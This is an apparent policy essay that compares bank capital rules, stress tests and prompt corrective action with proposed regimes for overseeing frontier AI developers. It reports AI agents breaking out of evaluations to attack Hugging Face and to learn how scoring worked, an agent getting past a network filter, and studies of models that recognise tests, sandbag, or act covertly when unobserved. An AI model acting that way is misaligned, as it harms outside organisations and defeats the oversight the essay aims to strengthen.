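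The answer also depends on the starting shares of computing power. When capability research has more than 64%, a small cut causes little delay, and research should give up whatever computing power customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share may be below 64%.

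The model assumes that safety research works. Gan also relied on judgement, not measurement, in setting how productive that research is, choosing a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The percentages in the table depend on these assumptions. If the starting chance is 25%, the best early rule reduces it to 14%. If the danger continues after the 18 months, one of Gan's rules leaves a chance of catastrophe above 99%.

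Other simplifications matter for policy. The model has one regulated company and represents its rivals by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. It treats the growth of computing power as fixed, although a company that could not use its chips as it wished might buy fewer. It does not compare a spending requirement with other tools, such as a limit on risk.

Gan finds that if safety research has no effect on capability, a regulator who must set the shares without knowing how productive the research is does almost as well as one who knows, with a difference of at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case. If safety research also makes models more capable, the difference can reach 5.9 points, because the developer loses less from the rule than officials expected and they could have required more. Officials therefore most need to know how much safety research and capability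 research overlap, which is also what companies have most reason to mislead them about.

### Mehta's three scores

A spending floor does not depend on how dangerous a company's models are. Mehta would instead measure how dangerous each model is and restrict it accordingly, much as a bank needs more capital for riskier loans. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot and cover the models that developers use internally.

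Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely used system. A powerful model on an isolated computer would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for very capable models.

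Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The independence score is at most 1, for a fully independent tester. The access score is 1 for a tester who can examine the model's internal workings, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, 0.4 for one who can send it questions at a high rate, and 0.2 for one with an ordinary user's access.

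The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Testers give the model hostile prompts and long tasks, then check whether it keeps refusing dangerous requests, obeying its rules and limiting its use of tools. Mehta does not give a formula for combining these results.

### A worked example

Mehta applies the scores to a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers at one large laboratory use as an assistant. The model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It scores 0.70 for autonomy (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85) because it has many tools and persistent memory but cannot release software itself. It scores 0.15 for reach (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it has few users but can write to a system that feeds code into the company's products.

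best estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

cautious estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Mehta uses the cautious estimate, which puts Model X in that tier, although the best estimate would not. The autonomy estimate has a wide range because the company disclosed only part of what the model's tools can do. Using the cautious estimate therefore means that a company that discloses less faces stricter rules.

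| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X falls 412 weighted hours short of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. It also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

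The company must then limit the model's network connections to an approved list, block it from writing to the code system until an independent audit is complete, and give it no new users or tools. It must also pay for more independent tests. A fully independent team with complete access could make up the 412-hour shortfall in 412 hours, but the company's own team would need almost 1,400 because each of its hours counts for only 0.3. Even at $1,000 an hour, the independent tests would cost about $400,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. The restrictions during testing would give the company a much stronger reason than this cost to open its models to outsiders.

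Every threshold and weight in the example is illustrative. Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and the proposed first step is a pilot at one laboratory to work out how to assign the values for autonomy and reach.

### Tightening the rules when progress speeds up

Bank regulators can require extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. The Basel Committee's guide compares total private debt, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. The extra requirement starts when debt is 2 percentage points above the trend and reaches 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. At 6 points it would be 1.25%, or $625m for a bank with $50bn of risk-weighted assets. The formula guides officials, who make the final decision.

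Mehta's version would use a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories is rising. Officials would also consider results on standard tests of AI agents and whether models had crossed danger thresholds declared in advance. They would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten the rules. The index would cover weeks to a few quarters, because AI changes faster than lending. Officials would relax the rules when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would make the rules more likely to survive a change of government.

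The index has a flaw. ECAR measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so that system always scores 1. If every laboratory's agents became twice as autonomous without using more computing power, the combined ECAR, which is the main input, would not change, though the other two inputs might reveal the increase. Model X could also leave the strictest tier without becoming any less dangerous. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the upper estimate for Model X's autonomy would fall from 0.85 to 0.425, and its cautious ECAR would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵.

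The buffers also serve different purposes. Banks build up extra capital in good years to use in bad ones. The Bank of England cut its requirement from 1% to zero in March 2020 so that banks could absorb losses from the pandemic and keep lending. An AI developer does not need looser restrictions after a disaster. Mehta's buffer is closer to a speed limit, and officials may never relax it if progress never slows.

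### How both differ from a capital ratio

| | Capital ratio | Spending floor | Mehta's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | The owners' money at a given date | Computing power used over a period | Estimates for one model |
| How an outsider checks it | Company accounts, which have to balance | Usage records, and a view of what each job was for | Factor tables and repeated tests |
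| What happens after a shortfall | The bank raises money or shrinks | The company does more safety work | The company restricts the model |

Bank capital is a stock, whereas safety spending is an input. A bank that had $5bn of capital last year still has it unless it has lost the money or paid it out, but a developer that spent $5.5bn on safety research last year may have learned a great deal or nothing. The nearest thing to a stock in Gan's model is accumulated safety knowledge, which is measured by how much it reduces the danger and so can't be read from a developer's accounts.

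The price of safety research also varies too much for spending to be a reliable measure of results. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a safety research problem to nine copies of its Claude model, which together spent 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power on it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This was Anthropic's own demonstration, on a task it chose. But if the result holds more widely, a company that found cheaper ways to do good research would still have to spend the full required amount, and might spend the remainder on work of little use.

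A floor also costs the owners more than a reserve of the same size. In the earlier example, shareholders still owned the money in the reserve, so they gave up about $80m a year for each $1bn. If the company spends $1bn on safety research, the money is gone, apart from any benefit to its products. Developers would therefore have a stronger incentive to relabel spending than to hide a shortfall in a reserve.

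Mehta concedes that capability, unlike capital, cannot be audited through accounts that must balance. Investors and lenders also reassess a bank's safety continuously, but no market does this for an AI laboratory. AI has no lender of last resort if the buffers fail, so preventive measures have to work.

### Gaming and the output floor

Bank regulators use a 72.5% output floor to limit the effect of banks underestimating their own risk. A bank whose own model puts its risk-weighted assets at half the standard figure can cut its required capital by only 27.5%. The Basel Committee agreed on the floor in 2017, and the European Union will not apply it in full until 2030.

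Mehta's counterpart is a public table of rules for assigning autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would score a model the same way. The company would publish its own score next to the standard one, and outside auditors could examine any difference. Regulators would penalise serious misreporting. Mehta does not set a percentage, and copying Basel's 72.5% would be a mistake. If the standard table gave Model X its cautious score of 6.4 × 10²⁵, that floor would let the company report 4.6 × 10²⁵, just below the strictest tier.

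The Basel floor also depends on standard weights based on long records of which loans fail. A standard table for AI would be based on expert opinion, so it could make companies' scores consistent without making them accurate. Casper and colleagues quote the financial economist Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Training compute, for example, may be a fair guide to danger today partly because companies have had little reason to disguise it.

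Companies could game the other two scores in different ways. CRTH counts hours of testing regardless of what the testers found, so a company could repeat easy tests until it reached 1,000 hours. Mehta would discount hours spent on overlapping tests. The company could also train its model on the tests that make up the ARS, which would raise the score without making the model safer in new situations. Officials could keep part of the test suite secret and replace it often, but a model that recognised the tests might still behave better during them than in ordinary use.

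## Stress tests for AI developers

Mehta's scores would describe one model at one time. Bank regulators also stress-test whole firms, and Hughes and Mehta have both suggested versions for AI.

### How a bank stress test works

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve to test the largest US banks. Those with at least $250bn of assets generally take the test every year, and those with $100bn to $250bn every other year. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains the process, which has four steps:

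1. **Scenario.** Officials describe a deep recession using 28 economic variables. They start with a path for unemployment and fit the others to it.
2. **Projected losses.** Officials estimate each bank's losses over nine quarters. For most loans they calculate the expected loss, using the default rates that the recession would cause. Banks with large trading businesses also take a sudden market shock at the start.
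3. **Capital after stress.** Income offsets part of the losses, and the rest comes out of capital. Officials assume that the bank keeps lending as before, so it cannot pass by shrinking.
4. **Consequence.** The bank must hold a stress capital buffer on top of the minimum ratio of 4.5%. The buffer equals the largest fall in its capital ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%.

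Suppose that $80bn of the imaginary bank's assets are loans. In the scenario, 10% of them default, the bank recovers half of what those borrowers owe, and it earns $1.5bn before losses. It plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of its $50bn of risk-weighted assets. Ignoring tax:

loan losses = $80bn × 10% × 50% = $4bn

capital after stress = $5bn + $1.5bn − $4bn = $2.5bn, or 5% of risk-weighted assets

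buffer = (10% − 5%) + 0.5% = 5.5%

requirement = 4.5% + 5.5% = 10%

The bank would end the recession half a point above the legal minimum. Its current ratio of 10% is exactly enough to avoid regulatory limits on its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

Bank regulators can set a pass mark for stress tests because losses and capital are both measured in dollars and the law already sets a minimum capital ratio. In the 2026 test, 32 banks had projected losses of nearly $708bn, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank stayed above the minimum.

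Passing a stress test is evidence only that a bank could survive the kind of crisis in the scenario. The 2026 scenario combined 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and short-term interest rates near zero. Rates usually fall in US recessions, but Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble because they rose, so this scenario would not have exposed its main weakness.

### What banks know in advance

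The Federal Reserve says its rules require it to give banks the stress test scenarios by 15 February, before it publishes the results in June. In October 2025 it also asked the public to comment on the 2026 scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025), and it later posted the final versions on its website. This contradicts Hughes, who writes that the Federal Reserve keeps its scenarios secret so that banks cannot practise for them.

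Officials withheld much of the detail of their models. Banks knew which variables mattered but not the full equations, so they could not calculate their results even with the scenario. They complained for years that the tests were subjective and sued in 2024 (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the old system "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable".

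In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' stress buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Its board approved the new stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

| | Before the 2026 rules | Under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Published before the test | Also open to public comment every year |
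| Models | General descriptions and lists of key variables | Equations and other technical details, with comment on major changes |
| Shock for banks with large trading businesses | One | Two, of which the costlier counts |
| Buffer | Based on the latest test | Based on the average of the last two tests, from 2028 |

The Federal Reserve expects its stress test changes to halve the yearly swings in banks' capital requirements, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Michael Barr, the governor who dissented, fears the test will lose its credibility.

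An earlier US test supports some of Barr's concern. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that guarantee much of the US mortgage market, published its stress test as a formal rule. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that its assumed fall in house prices was too mild. Both companies passed the test, but the government took control of them in 2008 and eventually put in about $190bn. The Federal Reserve plans to revise its scenarios every year, which should reduce the danger of its tests becoming outdated.

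Hughes's demand for unseen scenarios therefore goes further than bank practice, but it may suit AI better. A bank that prepares for a published recession scenario has to hold safer assets or more capital, which would also help it in other recessions, but a developer that knew the emergency in advance could write instructions for that emergency alone.

### Hughes's and Mehta's tests

Hughes proposes a test in which a developer's staff must override or shut down a system in an emergency they have not seen before, overseen by the supervisors assigned to that developer. He does not explain what would count as passing, and other companies might need testing too. If a model helped to run a power grid, the developer's staff could cut off the model, but the grid operator's staff would have to keep supplying power without it. If only the developer were tested, a quick shutdown could count as a success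 even if it would have caused a blackout.

Mehta proposes exercises in which one team plays the attackers and another defends. His scenarios include an insider who tries to steal from a laboratory through its internal AI agent, an attacker who tampers with the supply chain for training a model, and a sudden rise in capabilities at several laboratories. Observers would measure four things:

- time to triage, meaning how long it takes to judge how serious a report is and send it to the right people
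- mitigation uptake, which Mehta does not define but which presumably means how many of the recommended fixes people adopt
- dwell time, meaning how long an intruder remains in the system
- the quality of disclosure

A laboratory could score well on uptake even if it made every recommended fix two months late, so a test should also record how long each fix takes.

These exercises would test the government as much as the company. In Mehta's proposal, a government coordinator would send each report to one of four expert groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have instructions written in advance, such as isolating a network or revoking access. Mehta would compare this system with the usual response and use the results to adjust his safety buffers, but he does not propose that companies pass or fail.

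### A worked test of agents that exceed their permissions

The following test, which uses invented numbers, combines both ideas. A developer has 2,000 AI agents writing code on its internal network. Late on a Sunday, one of them uses a password it shouldn't have, moves to servers it isn't permitted to use and recruits other agents. The number of agents involved doubles every 15 minutes.

Officials run the test on a copy of the network with no outside connection. People from the test team control the rogue agents, and the alarms go to the company's real night staff. Only a few senior managers know the date.

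To set a time limit, suppose the staff can contain at most 16 rogue agents by hand. If the number starts at one and doubles every 15 minutes, it reaches 16 after four doublings, so the staff have 60 minutes.

| What officials measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A person with authority judges the event serious | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Staff stop every rogue agent | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
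| Staff report to the supervisor | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Essential customer services keep running | All | All |

A developer fails if it misses any limit, so this one fails. After 90 minutes, 64 agents would have been involved. The night engineer saw the alarm after 10 minutes but had no authority to stop the agents, and took another 40 minutes to reach a manager who did.

The supervisor would order the company to give night staff that authority. The staff would have 30 days to pass a second test with a different scenario, and the company's agents could not connect to outside systems until the staff passed. If the consequences of failing were not fixed in advance, the company could treat the result as little more than advice.

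The time limit depends on a guess about how fast rogue agents multiply. If their number doubled every 10 minutes, the staff would have only 40 minutes. Passing once would also prove little. To be 95% confident that the staff would fail fewer than one such test in ten, officials would need to see 29 passes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Fitting 29 surprise tests into a year would require one about every 12 or 13 days.

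### A test that caused real harm

The Federal Reserve's stress test is a calculation, so a scenario with 10% unemployment doesn't cause real job losses. Testing an AI system usually requires running it, so a mistake can harm people outside the test.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

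METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI did badly by the measures in the worked test. It identified its own agents nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had gone public. The company later paused some training, but no outside supervisor had set limits in advance or could order a pause.

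The incident also exposes a circular problem. Officials would run a stress test partly to find out whether a developer can contain its systems, but the test is safe only if the containment already works. They would need to check the containment separately first, and to give someone outside the company the means to stop the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A borrower defaults or repays regardless of what the Federal Reserve is calculating, so bank tests do not face the problem of evaluation awareness.

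Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of tests and ordinary uses. The best model rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary use 83% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. Both did better when the material showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed a conversation, which is a problem for tests of agents.

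Models also seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, and its evidence suggests that this awareness was one cause. Mehta cites earlier research in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests.

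The containment problem is worse when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Cutting a test off from the outside world protects other people, but it makes the test less like ordinary work and gives a capable model more clues. Connecting the test to real systems removes those clues but risks another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

The worked test avoids this problem because people play the rogue agents. It therefore tests the company's alarms and staff but can't show whether the model would ever behave this way. Officials would need other evidence for that, such as records of the model's behavior in everyday use.

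### No equivalent of capital after stress

Every loss in a bank's stress test comes out of the same capital, so officials can reduce the result to one ratio. The example AI test produces several time measurements and a list of services, and nobody has agreed how many minutes of delay a prompt report should offset. Officials can set a separate limit for each measure, as the table does, but they would have to justify each one without a benchmark like banks' legal minimum capital ratio of 4.5%.

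Capital can also cover losses outside the scenario, whereas a developer that can stop rogue agents in an hour may be no better at stopping a thief from copying its model's weights. Testing several scenarios would help, but it would not create a general reserve against the ones that officials left out.

### The case for testing anyway

The worked test was useful even though its time limit was a guess, because it showed that the night engineer could not stop the agents, a problem the company could fix the next day at almost no cost. Bowman wants bank tests to be used in a similar way. Banks also run their own tests, and she sees "tremendous value in comparing notes" between banks and examiners. An AI supervisor could likewise ask for the results of a developer's private drills.

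Comparing developers' results partly makes up for the lack of an agreed pass mark. If four developers stopped the rogue agents in 20 to 40 minutes and a fifth took five hours, officials would know which company to visit first. However, the companies would have to face similar conditions. The Federal Reserve uses its own models, independent of the banks' projections, partly so that it can compare the banks' results. Officials should likewise write and run the AI test themselves, although they would have to adapt it to each company's network.

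Stress tests can also calm the public. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks and found that ten needed about $75bn more capital between them. The results reassured investors, partly because they included bad news and partly because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise. European officials had less success in 2011, when the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed their test in July and needed a rescue in October.

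The Federal Reserve reports that the capital ratios of the banks it tests have more than doubled since 2009. It credits both stress tests and stronger capital rules, so the figures do not show how much the tests contributed.

A government could promise to restrict the systems of any AI developer that failed a stress test until the developer passed, but it could not promise to supply whatever the developer lacked. The public would have more reason to believe the promise of restrictions if some companies failed and if officials published the results without describing weaknesses that an attacker could use.

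## Fixed steps of intervention as risk rises

The developer in the worked stress test knew beforehand what would happen if it failed. US banks similarly know what will happen if their capital falls too low, because of the 1991 law on prompt corrective action.

Congress passed the law after the bank failures of the 1980s and early 1990s. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, one concern was that supervisors' use of discretion had not protected the deposit insurance fund. A supervisor may wait because the bank might recover, its managers will ask for more time, and closing it makes the trouble public. But the owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, so they may gamble on risky loans, and the fund pays if the loans fail. The law's stated purpose, in the U.S.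 Code's *Banks and Banking*, is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term cost to the fund.

### The five capital categories

These are the thresholds in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), as they stood in June 2026:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
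| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less | | | |

Common equity is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 capital adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds some long-term debt that takes losses before depositors do. The first three ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, while the leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with all assets, without risk weights. A bank that misses any one ratio drops to the lower category.

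If all $5bn of the imaginary bank's capital is common equity, its risk-weighted ratios are 10% and its leverage ratio is 5%, so it is only just well capitalised. The $3bn loss cuts those ratios to about 4% and 2%, which makes the bank significantly undercapitalised. Another loss of just over $60m would make it critically undercapitalised.

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Once a bank is undercapitalised, it normally has 45 days to file a plan to rebuild its capital, and its supervisor has 60 days to accept or reject the plan. Until the supervisor accepts it, the bank generally cannot grow, buy another company, open branches or enter a new line of business. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to a limit that would be about $2bn here.

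A significantly undercapitalised bank cannot give its senior executives bonuses or pay rises without the supervisor's approval. The supervisor must also take at least one stronger step, such as ordering the bank to sell new shares, forcing a merger or dismissing directors. A bank that is merely undercapitalised gets the same treatment if it fails to file an acceptable plan.

Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, its supervisor must appoint a receiver to take control of the bank and sell it or wind it up. The supervisor can take a different action only if it gives its reasons in writing and the FDIC agrees, and it must review that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about nine months, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several conditions, including positive net worth, and the heads of the supervising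 agency and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

A bank returns to a higher category when its ratios recover, but its parent's guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised for four quarters in a row.

### Capital as a late warning

The 2008 crisis was the first severe test of these rules. The inspectors general counted 489 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010, and 291 of them failed. They concluded that supervisors had generally taken the required steps, and that this had limited delay and kept failing banks from risky attempts to recover. But few options remained by the time the steps applied.

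The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more critical in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were similar to those at failed banks that never went through it. The rules may still have reduced losses, because nobody knows what the first group would have lost without them.

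Both reviews blame the use of capital as the trigger. Bad loans and poor management show up in a bank's capital only after they have done damage, and a bank can delay admitting that its loans have lost value. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, on average for over a year. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers for early action, such as the quality of a bank's loans. By June 2015, regulators had raised the capital thresholds but added no other trigger.

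The law already let supervisors demand a correction plan from a bank with problems other than capital, such as weak management or lending standards, but did not require them to. The inspectors general found that most agencies rarely demanded one. Supervisors generally did carry out the compulsory steps, and this difference is fairly good evidence for making steps compulsory, although supervisors said that their other powers worked as well.

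A capital trigger can fail to catch a bank in serious trouble, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratios, which GAO describes as strong in 2022. In March 2023 the bank sold some bonds at a loss, and depositors withdrew about $42bn in a day. Regulators closed it the next morning. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its fund at $20bn.

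Supervisors saw problems at Silicon Valley Bank as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement action by the time it failed, according to GAO. The San Francisco Fed downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began an enforcement action that August but had not finished it, the ABA Banking Journal reports. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, compared with about ten at other banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Prompt corrective action never applied because the bank never fell below the capital thresholds. GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring triggers other than capital.

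### A ladder for AI

An AI version of these rules would need triggers that officials can observe, each with a compulsory response. Lorica asks whether a proposed pause on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces further improvements, would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Officials who had to answer that before acting would lose weeks.

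The following ladder uses invented numbers and covers one danger, a model that can break into computer networks. Officials keep 40 simulated company networks that developers have never seen. Testers remove the model's safeguards and count how many of these networks it breaks into without human help. They repeat this test at intervals during training and again before the company uses the model internally. Certain incidents also trigger intervention.

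| Level | Trigger | Compulsory response | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The model breaks into 4 networks | Monthly tests, and a safeguards plan within 15 days | The developer carries out the plan for three months |
| Restricted | 12 networks, or an agent leaves its permitted network | No release, and no new users or tools inside the company | An outside team tries for 200 hours to defeat the safeguards and fails |
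| Halted | 24 networks, or agents break into another organisation | Training and use stop within 24 hours, except for supervised safety tests | Two outside teams try for 500 hours each and fail, then the model spends 60 days at the restricted level |

A developer could have its safeguards tested by outsiders before a model reached a trigger. If the safeguards had already passed the test for a level, the model's test score alone would not bring that level's restrictions. This would give the developer a reason to build safeguards early, much as a bank that expects losses has a reason to raise capital before they occur. An incident would still bring the restrictions, because it would be evidence that the safeguards had failed.

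The developer could not certify its own results. Officials would assign the outside team, and a named official would have to sign each result within 48 hours. To lift a restriction without the required evidence, the supervisor would have to give written reasons and get a second agency's agreement, and the permission would lapse after 30 days.

In banking, the second signature comes from the FDIC, which has a reason to be strict because its fund pays if the bank fails. No AI agency has money at stake like this. For hacking risks, the best substitute may be the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, since it would have to deal with the results of a wrong decision.

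A bank recovers by raising capital, but a model that could break into 24 networks in March can probably still do so in June. The tests in the last column of the table therefore assess the safeguards rather than the model's ability. An open-weight developer cannot recall its model, so it would have to pass the tests before publication.

### Companies' own thresholds

Many developers already have something like fixed steps in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

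OpenAI's framework is the closest to the worked ladder. Under it, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For biology, High means a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

Most of these thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a model meets them. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Numerical thresholds are easier to enforce, but a benchmark score may not accurately predict how much a model would help a real attacker.

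The main difference from bank regulation is that the company writes the thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are good enough and can change the policy. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. Mehta writes that the new policy substitutes published safety roadmaps and risk reports for earlier commitments to halt work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

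That keeps a careful company from falling behind, but the commitment no longer holds when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A bank cannot lower its minimum capital ratio because a rival is catching up. Fixed steps set in law would bind every US developer at once, though not their foreign competitors.

California's law partly takes this approach. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses thresholds, and to comply with that framework. But the developer still chooses the thresholds, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

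### Restrictions and pauses in 2026

Officials and companies intervened several times in 2026 without following fixed steps. The June export controls blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

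The companies also stopped some work themselves. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

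An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot in the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training again, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

| | Trigger | Who decided | Duration | Way back |
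|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | National security concerns, with little published evidence | Commerce Department | Weeks | Private negotiation |
| OpenAI's Sol, June | Safety problems that officials had identified | OpenAI, under White House pressure | Weeks | Changes to the model and private negotiation |
| OpenAI, August | Followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's own judgement |
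| Anthropic, summer | Followed the breaches of three organisations | Anthropic | Several weeks | Anthropic's own judgement |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI | No end date announced | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |

In the two government cases, a developer could not have known beforehand which test result would bring a restriction or what evidence would end it. Under published, fixed steps of intervention, officials would have had to identify a threshold that Anthropic's models had crossed and apply the same threshold to its rivals.

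The company pauses support voluntary action more than critics might expect. In September OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which is stricter than the restricted level in the worked ladder. It also cut off live internet access during training and used its strongest models to test the new barriers, as Lorica describes. But the pauses followed incidents, and no outsider had to approve the repairs before work resumed.

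Even with fixed steps of intervention, a compulsory halt could not have begun during the nine days that OpenAI took to identify its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

### Jumps past several steps

Supervisors can usually expect a bank's capital to pass through each category in turn, but a new AI model may be far more capable than the last one. If a developer's previous model broke into four networks and its next one breaks into 26, the developer goes straight from watch to halted and skips the restricted level, which was meant to give it time to prepare.

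Banks can also jump categories. The imaginary bank's $3bn loss took it past two, and Silicon Valley Bank was closed without passing through any. But banks rarely collapse suddenly, whereas any large training run could produce a jump.

Tests during training might catch the model at 12 networks. Officials could also treat any untested model as one level more dangerous than its predecessor until the results arrived. This would slow some harmless models for a few days and would cover a jump of one level but not two.

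### Concealment and races

A developer that faces restrictions once its model can break into 12 networks has a reason not to find out whether it can. Ball and Ramakrishnan made this point about any law triggered by dangerous capabilities. Banks are similarly tempted to delay admitting losses. Bank rules partly address this by moving a bank that files no plan to a stricter level of treatment. AI rules could likewise move a developer to a stricter level if it missed a test or kept testers away from a model. That would not help if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

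Mehta warns that thresholds may also lead companies to rush to cross a milestone before stricter requirements arrive. If the ladder took effect on 1 July, for example, a developer might release a model in June with less testing than it would otherwise have done. Mehta suggests gradual and predictable steps, a role for developers in setting thresholds, and strong audits with penalties for false reports.

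### Wrong decisions under compulsion

Compulsory steps protect officials from pressure. If a model earns $50bn a year, each week of a halt costs its developer about $1bn in revenue, and its executives will lobby hard in Washington to end it. They have less reason to lobby an official who has no power to lift the halt. The bank reviews support this argument, since supervisors generally acted when they were required to.

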